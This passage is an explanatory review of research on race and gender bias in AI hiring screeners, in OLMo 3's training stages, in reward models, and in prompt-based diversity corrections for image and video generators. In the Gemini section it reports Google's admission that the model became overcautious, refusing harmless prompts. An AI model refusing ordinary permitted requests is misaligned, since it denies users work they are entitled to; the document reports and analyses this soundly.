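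There is better evidence that later chat models seldom favour White names or men in this kind of screening. In a separate audit using applications for teaching jobs, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates (*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*). They also suspect post-training is the cause, though again only as a hypothesis.

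Yes-or-no answers also limit comparisons between models. At temperature zero a model always gives the more likely answer, so a name that lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 60% doesn't change the answer, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% does. The size of a gap therefore depends on how many candidates are near the borderline as well as on how much the name matters. This makes it hard to compare GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted 91% of the candidates in the race test, with GPT-oss-120b, which accepted 13%. GPT-oss-120b accepted 45% in the gender test under the same instructions, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Where a model's word probabilities are available, comparing the log-odds of "yes" for the two names avoids the borderline problem.

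One-word answers are also unlike most real use, where a model has a full job description and writes out its reasons. In a more realistic setting, the bias may have the same direction but a different size. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic context.

### Black men, and men in healthcare

In a hypothetical example, a model advances 50% of White men, 52% of White women, 48% of Black men and 56% of Black women. Black candidates advance more often than White candidates on average, by 52% to 51%, and women advance more often than men, but Black men advance least often of the four groups.

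In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. Each résumé had a randomly assigned name that signalled race and gender. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower ones. The researchers' own summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, describes both effects as systematic across leading models.

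That result conflicts with the audit by Gao and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 favoured men. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, and a score out of 100 can show small differences that a yes-or-no answer misses. The findings about Black men are easier to reconcile. Gao and colleagues created all four combinations of race and gender but published only the pooled gaps, and a pooled preference for Black-coded names is compatible with a penalty for Black men. Separate results for the four groups would show whether there was such a penalty.

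Human employers show a related interaction between race and gender. Kline and colleagues found that a female name raised the contact rate by 0.7 percentage points for White applicants and lowered it by 0.7 points for Black applicants. Each effect alone was marginally significant, but the difference between them was clear.

Bias can also vary by profession. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) tested ten models for gender bias in hiring and found that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most of all in healthcare. This could be overcorrection, but it could equally come from the old stereotype that nurses are women, which could lead a model to mark down a male nurse even if no developer had tried to help women. Bias against men in a male-dominated trade such as construction would be much better evidence of overcorrection.

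Auditors should report results by profession and include enough male-dominated and female-dominated jobs to compare them. If men fare worse in healthcare and women fare worse in construction, the model is applying stereotypes about which jobs suit each gender. If men fare worse in both, it has a general preference for women. A model can have both problems, in which case the gap against men will be wider in healthcare than in construction.

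### Tests in which White names or men come out ahead

Some studies from the same period found that models favoured White names, often by what look like huge margins. The best-known is *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). According to the University of Washington, where Wilson and Caliskan did the work, the three models they tested favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. The models never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

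These percentages are the share of comparisons that favoured a group, not the size of the advantage. A tiny but consistent preference could produce a figure of 85%, so that figure can't be compared with a 2-point gap in callbacks.

The models were also of a different type. They were embedding models, which turn a whole document into a single vector and write no answer. A screening system built on one converts the job description into a vector **j** and each résumé into a vector **r**, and ranks the résumés by cosine similarity:

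similarity = (**j** · **r**) ÷ (|**j**| × |**r**|).

The name is part of the résumé, so it moves **r** a little, and any association between the name and the profession affects the ranking directly. This is similar to the word-vector tests of 2016. Developers train embedding models to place related texts near each other, whereas they train chat models to give answers that people approve of. If training for approval produced the preference for women and Black candidates in chat models, embedding models are unlikely to have acquired it. An employer's software may use an embedding model to find candidates and a chat model to assess them, and the two steps could then be biased in opposite directions.

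The type of model can't explain every disagreement, though. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) gave language models the role of a hiring manager and varied only the applicant's first name. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: the models preferred White female-sounding names, and the salaries they suggested differed by up to 5% between groups. This preference is consistent with the advantage for women in other studies, and it shows that a model can favour women without favouring non-White applicants.

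Whether a model favours men or women can depend on the task. Keita and colleagues produced twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. As an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated $899 more for the White male versions than for the White female ones. The same model favoured women by 1.85 points in the phone-interview audit, and Zhang and colleagues also found that it favoured women when choosing between two names. It seems that a model can favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them.

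The comparison is not quite fair, because the résumés in the salary test differed in more than names. The male versions also had "he/him" pronouns and stereotypically male descriptions such as "technical", while the female versions had words such as "understanding". In a follow-up with four models and 300 résumés, the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the salary estimate in three of the models when they were given the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one when they were given the senior expert role. Where the effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

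Audits also disagree partly because they use different names and other signals. Keita and colleagues checked whether four models could identify the intended group from the complete profile, which included affiliations and sometimes a language. The models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but only 8% of the time for White ones, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. Some audits that set out to compare White and Black applicants may therefore be comparing applicants of no obvious race with Black applicants. Names from the famous field experiments can also be a problem because the papers that list them are widely available online, and a model may have learned that a résumé from Lakisha or Jamal often belongs to a discrimination test.

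When a test shows a model two candidates at once, their order can affect the result. *Fragile preferences* found that the position of a résumé in the prompt generally mattered more than the candidate's gender or name. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which order effects and ties were about as large as the demographic effects. An auditor who uses this format has to run every comparison in both orders and allow the model to declare a tie.

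Human reviewers do not reliably catch the resulting errors. The University of Washington reports an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI. The participants showed little racial bias on their own, but when the AI's recommendations were biased, their choices followed those recommendations.

### A screener that can't tell candidates apart

A program that gives every applicant 90 out of 100 will pass any paired audit. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) showed that this is a practical problem. The study tested free versions of eight AI services, both with résumés that differed only in the name and email address and with résumés that didn't fit the job.

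The fast version of Grok looked perfectly fair on two of the three résumés in the name test. For a finance manager and an HR manager, its average score was the same for Black, Hispanic and White men and women, and for a version with the name removed. Webster then entered the HR manager's résumé for an HR job, along with two that belonged to other lines of work:

| Résumé submitted for the HR job | Grok, fast version | ChatGPT, fast version |
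|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 92 | 83 |
| Call-centre team manager in banking | 92 | 61 |
| Senior finance manager | 89 | 24 |

Across all the jobs, whether the résumé matched the role explained 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's scores but none in Grok's. Grok did recognise some unsuitable candidates, giving a résumé from restaurant-type service work an average of 15 out of 100 for a finance director's job. But it gave 92 to a similar résumé stuffed with misused financial terms, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. The slow version of Mistral's LeChat made the same mistake, scoring the two résumés 10 and 89.5.

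The study used only three main résumés, and newer versions have replaced the models it tested, so its ranking of companies is of little use now. The problem it identified affects other audits, including the one by Gao and colleagues. Their prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date but no list of requirements, so the models had little to judge candidates against. GPT-5.4-mini may have shown no clear gap because it judged fairly, or partly because the task required very little judgment.

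Google's fast Gemini model scored an underqualified candidate 8 to 24 points lower with a name than without one, whichever group the name suggested. Comparing only Black and White names would have missed most of that effect.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 real past applications with names removed, and compared the models' scores with what happened to the applicants. Given a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, GPT-4o scored the successful one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It selected men and women at almost equal rates, but it selected 76.6% of Asian applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants, an impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) of 0.77.

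The model's input contained no names, so a paired audit of names could not have detected that difference. The difference might reflect qualifications, or clues to race other than names in the text. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and their product scored best on nearly every measure. Their definition of success also depends on employers' past decisions, which may have been biased.

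An auditor can test fairness and competence together by varying the qualifications as well as the name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with employers. Their stronger résumés raised callbacks by 2.29 percentage points for White names and by 0.51 points for Black names, and chance could easily explain the smaller increase. To test a model, an auditor can add a relevant certificate or remove a required year of experience, then check that the acceptance rate changes in the right direction and by a similar amount for every group. If the rate hardly changes for any group, the absence of a racial or gender gap is not evidence of fairness.

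## Finding the training stage at which the bias shifts

A test of a finished model can show that it writes too many women into a profession, but not why. Pre-training text, example answers, preference data and reinforcement learning have all shaped the model by then, and any of them could be responsible. Comparing an old model such as GPT-2 XL or GPT-3.5-turbo with its successors doesn't isolate the cause either, because they may differ in more than their post-training.

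A few developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. Researchers can give each checkpoint the same task and see when the behaviour changes.

### Four versions of OLMo 3

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak applied this approach to four versions of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3: the base model, a version fine-tuned on about 2.1 million example requests and answers, a version then trained on preferences, and the final version after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

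Each version wrote short life stories of imaginary workers in 15 occupations, from carpenter and mechanic to secretary and nurse, with or without a university education. One type of prompt stated the worker's gender, and the other asked the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. With four temperature settings, this produced 9,600 stories per prompt type. Another language model then judged the worker's gender in each story. When the prompt had stated the gender, the judgment matched it in 90.5% of stories and named the opposite gender in 5.5%.

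For the stories in which OLMo 3 chose the gender, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

log-odds of a woman = constant + training stage + occupation + education + temperature.

| Version | Odds of a woman, relative to base | 95% interval | A job at 50% women becomes | A job at 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| After preferences | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 24% |
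| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 26% |

Nearly three quarters of the total rise in log-odds had happened by the end of fine-tuning on example answers. The paper describes an increase at every stage, but it compares each stage only with the base model, and the intervals overlap so much that the two later increases could be due to chance.

Occupation had a far larger effect than training. The odds that a secretary was a woman were more than a thousand times the odds for a carpenter. The equation applies the same shift to every occupation at each stage, so its odds ratios can't show whether the ranking of occupations changed. A university education doubled the odds that a person was a woman, almost as large an effect as that of the fine-tuning.

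### Stories about women became more alike

When the prompt stated the gender, the researchers compared the stories themselves. Semantic diversity measures how much the stories written for one profile differ in meaning. Sentiment measures how positive the language is, and regard how favourably a story presents the person. Adding the gap in the base model to the reported change at each stage gives the gap between stories about women and stories about men, in standard deviations:

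| Women's stories minus men's | Base | After example answers | After preferences | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity | +0.23 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Sentiment | +0.04 | +0.51 | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Regard | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.49 | +0.37 |

Post-training made OLMo 3's stories about men much more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women became only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after fine-tuning, with no detectable gain at the later stages. Sentiment and regard fell for both genders, but sentiment fell less for women, as did regard after preference training. The post-trained model therefore describes women in warmer terms than men, but its stories about women vary less. Most of these effects disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

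### Why OLMo 3 does not show a simple reversal

The effect of pre-training and post-training on gender bias differs between models. In the first OLMo, pre-training created a bias towards men, making women scarcer in the base model's output than in its training text, and post-training reversed it. In OLMo 3's base model, women were already overrepresented relative to the American workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which the researchers chose their 15. Post-training strengthened this lean towards women, except in the most male-dominated jobs, where women's share stayed at or below the real one.

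As in the study of the first OLMo, the prompts also changed after the base model. The researchers gave OLMo 3's base model a first-person introduction and the opening words of a story, and told the other three versions to write one. The odds ratio of 2.31 combines the effects of fine-tuning and different wording. The three later versions shared a prompt, and across them the odds rose by a factor of 1.36 (3.14 ÷ 2.31), which would raise the share of women in a job from 50% to 58%. This shift, which isn't affected by different wording, is much smaller, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

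The fine-tuning data doesn't obviously explain the shift. It contains 7.7% more female words, such as "she" and "mother", than male ones (2.41 million versus 2.24 million). A model that copied this ratio would make 52% of its characters women. Where the data mentions the 15 occupations, the workers are mostly male.

However, Gadhia and colleagues labelled those workers using only the users' side of each conversation. Fine-tuning usually trains a model on the answers, so the audit of occupations missed the text that OLMo 3 was trained to imitate. The total word count has a different weakness, because a few thousand stories and character sketches could affect how a model writes fiction but barely change a count across two million examples.

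### Stereotypes that barely change after pre-training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the OLMo results. It tested more than 780 checkpoints, including some from several sizes of OLMo 2, and found that bias appears early in pre-training and then stays about the same. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was learning basic language skills.

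Their tests paired a stereotyped sentence with one that isn't, such as a sentence that calls Italians lazy and the same sentence with "diligent" instead. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely. It doesn't measure how often a model makes engineers or nurses female. If post-training made women more likely in every job, the change would fit the stereotype for nurses and go against it for engineers, so the two effects would largely cancel in the score. The two sets of results are compatible if pre-training establishes the stereotypes and post-training mostly changes the overall share of women.

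Yahia and colleagues also tested three small models by adding noise to the numbers representing a sentence's subject ("Italy" in the example), which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal numbers at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. Numbers from the base model restored the preference in the post-trained model about as well as its own did, and vice versa. This suggests post-training left the underlying representation in place. After post-training, racial stereotypes were slightly weaker in all three models, while stereotypes about professions were stronger in two and weaker in the third.

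The paper concludes that effective correction has to happen during pre-training. Its evidence supports only the narrower claim that ordinary post-training leaves stereotypes mostly intact, because the paper did not test post-training designed to remove them.

### Do reward models favour women?

Preference training is an obvious candidate for the stage at which the bias shifts. Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers so that it can score new answers, then use those scores in reinforcement learning. If raters even slightly preferred stories about women, the finished model could write many more of them.

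In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Reddit advice, with upvotes as the measure of quality, and then scored identical answers that began with "I am a woman", "I am a man" or neither. In a reward model trained on legal advice, the answer from "a woman" beat the one from "a man" about 90% of the time, and "I am black" beat "I am white" about 79% of the time. Before this training, the underlying language models differed in which groups they favoured. Afterwards they all favoured women and mostly favoured Black speakers, which suggests that the bias came from the preference data.

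Reward models trained on data from the AI company Anthropic gave different results. They gave the highest scores to answers that didn't mention gender, scored women level with or slightly ahead of men, and tended to favour "I am white" over "I am black". This test also concerns the person giving advice, so it is only indirect evidence about the characters in a story.

Other reward models favour men and White people. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) had Skywork, a widely used reward model, score the same answer to two versions of a request that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. The answer scored higher with the White version 69.0% of the time and with the male version 73.8% of the time.

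Most of that preference has no effect on training. In the method they used, the model writes 16 answers to one prompt, and each answer's score becomes

adjusted score = (score − average of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16.

If Skywork adds a quarter of a point to every answer to a prompt that mentions a man, the average score for that prompt rises by the same amount and the bonus cancels out. But answers also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, which means the reward model favours answers tailored to the person's race or gender. This preference is smaller, but it does not cancel out. Demir and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned only on conversations that never mentioned people, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. The model became more helpful, but it also treated otherwise identical requests more differently than before. This is good evidence that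 a reward model can create a bias during post-training. It doesn't explain a lean towards women in stories, where the prompt mentions no gender and training compares the answers directly with each other.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested image reward models on closely matched pictures of men and women with the same job prompt. Scores tended to be higher for men in male-dominated occupations and for women in female-dominated ones. However, men still scored higher in many mostly female occupations, while women did not score higher in mostly male ones.

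They also started with pictures of people from different groups and adjusted the generator's initial noise to raise a reward model's score, using prompts that mentioned no race or gender. Of the non-White people, 89% became White with the reward model HPS and 76% with ImageReward. Raising the ImageReward score also turned more than 39% of the women into men. The experiment suggests that preference training would reinforce the male default in image models, although it changed individual pictures and did not retrain a generator. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) traces gender and ethnic preferences from human ratings through image reward models to video generators.

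Demographic differences in scoring seem to be common. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found significant differences in every text reward model it tested, but their direction varies too much to explain why so many language models now lean towards women. A particular preference is also hard to trace to its origin. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) points out that developers rarely disclose who rated their data.

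The timing also counts against this explanation, because most of OLMo 3's shift came before any preference training. In the first OLMo, fine-tuning raised women's average share by 19 percentage points and preference training added another 17, but those preferences were distilled from another AI model, so human raters could have influenced them only indirectly.

### Text from other models, and deliberate balancing

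Developers often use an existing assistant to write the example answers for a new one. If the older assistant mostly writes about women, the new model will learn to do the same. This would explain why the shift happens mainly during fine-tuning, and why models from competing companies lean the same way. It might also explain the result for OLMo 3's base model, since recent web text includes a lot of writing by chatbots.

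This explanation best fits the timing, but nobody has yet counted the men and women in the example answers. It also does not explain how the older assistants acquired the habit.

The pattern in the first OLMo doesn't look like the result of developers deliberately adding women to reach a sensible target. Thaler and colleagues found that healthcare support jobs were on average 2 points from an even split between men and women in the base model, 25 points away after fine-tuning and 37 after preference training. Cleaning jobs went from 4 points to 25 and then 33. A developer aiming for equal shares would have left both groups of jobs alone, and one aiming for workforce shares would not have made women the majority in most occupations.

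A cruder effort could still have had this effect, for example if developers added stories about successful women without checking which jobs needed them. Companies that keep their training data private could settle the question for their own models, but outsiders can't.

### What a causal test would require

Checkpoints narrow down when a change happened, but to show what caused it, researchers would have to change one part of the training and train the model again. For OLMo 3, they could fine-tune three copies of the base model on the same example answers, leaving the characters' genders unchanged for the first copy, swapping them for the second and balancing them evenly for the third. If the example answers caused the shift, swapping the genders should reverse it. If all three copies still write more women, the cause is somewhere else.

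The same approach works for preferences. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used 200 pairs of hiring recommendations. Where the preferred answer was not the stereotyped one, it switched the preference in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of cases and refitted the reward model at each percentage. A bias that grows steadily with the percentage is hard to attribute to anything other than the switched preferences. For stories, the two versions in each pair should differ only in the character's gender, and the prompt should not mention gender.

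Every copy, including the base model, should get the same test prompt. An unfinished story would work, because both base and post-trained models can continue text. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the starting numbers and the order of the data. Across ten seeds, Yahia and colleagues found that overall bias scores had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. With only one run per version, a researcher could mistake that kind of variation for an effect of the data.

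The test would also have to go beyond OLMo 3, since the existing study covers one fairly small model writing in English about men and women. The researchers invited the model to choose an ethnicity but analysed only gender. There is still no comparable count, for each training stage, of how often a model portrays engineers or nurses as Black, White, Asian or Hispanic.

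## Correcting with instructions in the prompt

A diversity instruction is wording added to a prompt to ask for varied or unbiased output. Anyone can add one, even on a closed commercial service, whereas only a model's owner can retrain the model. The instruction costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't change the model's associations, so the result depends on how the added words interact with them.

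### How the added words take effect

Users can type the instruction themselves, or the company running the service can add it without showing them. Companies commonly do this in two ways. The simpler way is to have ordinary software attach a word such as "woman" or "Black" to some of the prompts. The other is to have a language model rewrite each request before it reaches the image generator. The model follows a system prompt, which contains standing directions from the developer that users don't normally see. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* points out that people may not know their request has changed.

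Either way, the image generator receives a longer caption. Adding "woman" fairly predictably makes the picture more like training pictures with that word in their captions. The effect of "diverse" is much less predictable, because a single face can't be diverse. Many services draw each picture with no record of the others, so the generator can't make half of them men. If "diverse" pushes one face towards a Black woman, it will probably push the others the same way.

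A system prompt can add gender even if it doesn't mention gender. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied image generators that use a language model to interpret prompts. They turned the language model's internal version of neutral job prompts back into text and found many gendered words. These words became much rarer when they removed the developer's system prompt. The demographic details in the recovered text matched those in the finished pictures 64% of the time.

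### Why a uniform rule misfires

Suppose software adds "woman" to half of all prompts that name a job, and the generator always follows that instruction. If *s* is the share of women without the rule, the new share is 0.5 + 0.5*s*.

| Job | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5% | 52.5% |
| A mixed job | 50% | 75% |
| Nurse | 95% | 97.5% |

If the target is equal shares of men and women, the rule works almost perfectly for engineers. A developer who tested only male-dominated jobs would think it worked. But it halves the number of male nurses and raises the average share of women across the three jobs from 50% to 75%. The jobs also stay in the same order when ranked by their share of women.

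More generally, if software adds a gender word to a share *q* of prompts, and a share *r* of those words are "woman", then

new share of women = (1 − *q*) × *s* + *q* × *r*.

The rule moves every job's share of women towards *r*, and *q* sets how far. Adding only "woman" makes *r* 100%, which is unlikely to be anyone's goal. If the software instead added "woman" or "man" with equal probability to half of the prompts, engineers would go from 5% to 27.5% women and nurses from 95% to 72.5%. Doing this for every prompt would bring both to 50%. Random choice would still wrongly show men among US Army nurses in 1944, and would sometimes contradict a user who had asked for a male nurse.

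### Hidden words in DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, published on July 18, 2022, announced a new technique for the company's image generator. The technique applied when a prompt such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. It aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which would mean showing about half of all nurses as men. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement doesn't include a starting figure, so the increase could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%.

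OpenAI didn't say what the technique was, but a user worked it out the same day. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells" and got pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "female". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some prompts, and that here they had completed the sentence. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that researchers had noticed the same thing.

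Offert and Phan wrote that the technique "did not fix the model but the user", though they acknowledged that the pictures showed a more even mix of genders and races. Baio's prompt also suggests that the trigger was broader than OpenAI had said, because "a sign that spells" doesn't describe a person.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrites vague image requests into detailed ones, and that the company tuned ChatGPT's instructions to describe a wider range of people when the user hadn't specified who should appear. In early trials, the people in the pictures had been mostly White, young and female, so a rule that added "woman" to prompts would have worsened the gender imbalance.

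OpenAI tested whether the system changed the prompts it should change, and how often it added each race and gender. The score, which is meaningful only for comparison, rose from 60.8 to 64.0 with the tuned instructions. Having a second language model check and rewrite the prompt raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, citing the trade-off with speed and user experience.

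Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to nonhuman things. An added word could also affect the wrong person. In one example, describing a guitarist as Asian made the violinist beside him look Asian too, though describing him as African had no similar effect. OpenAI acknowledged that its default mix might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

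### Gemini's pictures of popes and Founding Fathers

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. Requests for America's Founding Fathers and for Catholic popes produced women and men of various races, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator Is Coming to Gemini* (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that the pictures often played down or left out White people, and that Google stopped Gemini from generating people on February 22. The 2025 executive order cites images like Gemini's as a warning.

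The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He named two faults. The first was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Someone who asks for football players may well want a mix of people, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

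The second fault was that the model had become too cautious over time, treating harmless prompts as sensitive and refusing them. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group. An audit that counts only the people in finished pictures would miss this fault, because a refusal produces no picture.

The first fault is a uniform rule without exceptions for context. The incident shows what happens when a correction ignores context, but it isn't clear evidence about prompts in particular, because Google didn't specify in its statement whether the "tuning" was a hidden instruction, further training or both.

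Google promised extensive testing before turning the feature back on, and the pause lasted about six months. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the return to August 28. Google's *New in Gemini* announced a new image model, Imagen 3, to replace Imagen 2, which had made the earlier pictures. According to NBC Los Angeles, paying users would get early access to generating pictures of people, starting in English. The new version would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, or any of minors. Dave Citron, a product director for Gemini, said Google had made technical improvements but the tool was still imperfect.

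### The same instruction in five image models

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, measured how one visible instruction affected the pictures produced by five image models. They requested pictures of a chief executive, a nurse, a software engineer, a teacher and an athlete, generating 10 for each combination of model, job and prompt. The plain prompts were phrases such as "A CEO in an office". The modified prompts added "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch", along with requests for a single person, a realistic style and no stereotypes. At least two people labelled each picture.

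| Model and job | Women, plain prompt | Women, with instruction | White, plain prompt | White, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2, chief executive | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |
| Grok-2, software engineer | 0% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-2, athlete | 0% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagen 4, chief executive | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| SDXL Turbo, teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
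| FLUX.1-dev, chief executive | 56% | 33% | 100% | 60% |

In 8 of the 25 combinations of model and job, White people no longer appeared after the instruction was added. Sometimes a single other group replaced them. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian.

The gender results closely resemble those of a uniform rule. The plain prompt produced no women in eight combinations, and the instruction added women to all eight. In another nine, women made up at least 90% of the pictures under the plain prompt. The instruction raised the share of men in only two of these, Imagen 4's nurses and DALL-E 3's athletes.

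The wording may explain some of this. The instruction asks for diversity "across the batch", but the published sample code requests one picture at a time, so when the model draws one chief executive, it has no information about the gender of the other nine.

Ten pictures are enough to detect a complete reversal, but few smaller changes. If none of the ten shows a woman, the true share of women could still be about 30%, and if all ten do, it could be as low as 70%. Grok-2's change from no female chief executives to ten is far too large to be chance. Imagen 4's change from ten female nurses to four would happen about once in 90 tries if the instruction had no effect, which is less convincing when there are 25 combinations to pick from. The true share of women among Imagen 4's nurses after the instruction could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so it is unclear whether it has fallen below half. The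 smaller changes, such as FLUX.1-dev's chief executives or Grok-2's single female athlete, show nothing by themselves.

Some percentages can't come from ten pictures. For example, 56% fits five out of nine. The race percentages leave out anyone the labellers did not see as Asian, Black or White. Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the study a pilot.

DALL-E 3 is a special case because a hidden instruction may already have been added to its plain prompts. With plain prompts, every nurse it drew was Asian and 70% of the nurses were men, while 70% of the chief executives were women. When outsiders add their own instruction to a prompt for such a service, they may be measuring the effect of a second correction on top of the first.

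### Videos of nurses, janitors and Nobel laureates

Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, tested instructions on Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They made 30 five-second videos of a face for each of 17 occupations and 7 awards. They then repeated this with "Please ensure that your output is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes" added to the prompt, and again with "response" in place of "output".

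They did not count men and women. Instead, an image-reading model called CLIP turned 20 frames of each video into vectors, which they averaged. For each video *x* of, say, a nurse, they computed

*s*(*x*) = average similarity of *x* to 30 videos of men − average similarity of *x* to 30 videos of women.

The effect size *d* is the average of *s*(*x*) over the 30 nurse videos, divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the videos are more like those of men than those of women or, for race, more like those of European Americans than those of African Americans. A negative value means the reverse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and the study treats anything between −0.2 and 0.2 as neutral.

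Without an instruction, the gender scores correlated at 0.93 with the percentage of men in each occupation, and the race scores at 0.83 with the percentage of White workers. The added sentences moved nearly everything in one direction, towards women and Black people:

- Occupations associated with men or White people moved into or close to the neutral range, which is what the instruction was for.
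- Nurses and elementary school teachers already leaned female and became more so.
- Janitors, postal workers and security guards had leaned slightly towards White people, and now leaned towards Black people.
- Nobel Peace Prize laureates went from −0.10 on gender to −0.23 with one sentence and −0.26 with the other.

Sun and colleagues say the change for janitors and postal workers worsened a bias, because these jobs are stereotypically Black. It is also an overcorrection, because the score crossed zero. If the target is the American workforce, the new lean is in the wrong direction, since 60.5% of janitors are White and 17.9% are Black. A viewer would see fewer White lawyers and scientists, which weakens a stereotype, but also fewer White janitors and more Black ones, which strengthens one.

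The Peace Prize changes of 0.13 and 0.16 could easily be noise, because with 30 independent videos, chance alone can move a score near zero by about 0.36 in either direction. For awards, the sentence with "output" reduced the race scores significantly, but the one with "response" did not. Such a small change in wording shouldn't matter much, which is another reason to distrust small differences.

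A neutral score also doesn't guarantee an even mix. Sora's doctors scored −0.04 on gender with no instruction, although human viewers saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos. Clothing seems to have distorted the score, which rose above 0.8 when the researchers compared the doctors with videos of male and female doctors rather than with videos of ordinary men and women. Some occupations that the instruction apparently brought into the neutral range may therefore still show mostly men, and checking this requires counting the people in the videos.

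### Instructions to language models

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four open language models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon families on 3,160 pronoun sentences like the one about the engineer and the secretary. In half of them the grammar settles whom the pronoun refers to, and in the other half it could be either person. For each of 40 jobs,

selection bias = how often the model picks the job when the pronoun is male − how often it picks it when the pronoun is female.

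The average of these figures, ignoring their signs, gives the size of the bias. The researchers also compared the 40 figures with those from the model's bare word probabilities, before they posed the task as a question. A correlation near 1 means that the prompt left the pattern across jobs as it was, even if it reduced the size of the bias. These are the results for the smaller Llama model, with eight billion parameters:

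| Added to the question | Average selection bias | Correlation with the original pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8 points | 0.98 |
| An instruction to avoid bias | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| A request to explain possible stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| A claim that most flutists are men and most drummers women | 9.3 | −0.47 |
| The same claim with "all" instead of "most" | 18.1 | −0.62 |

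The plain instruction barely helped, even though it was the best of the eleven wordings the researchers tried. Asking the model to reflect on stereotypes made the results slightly worse. The image models failed differently, since a similar sentence often changed the people completely.

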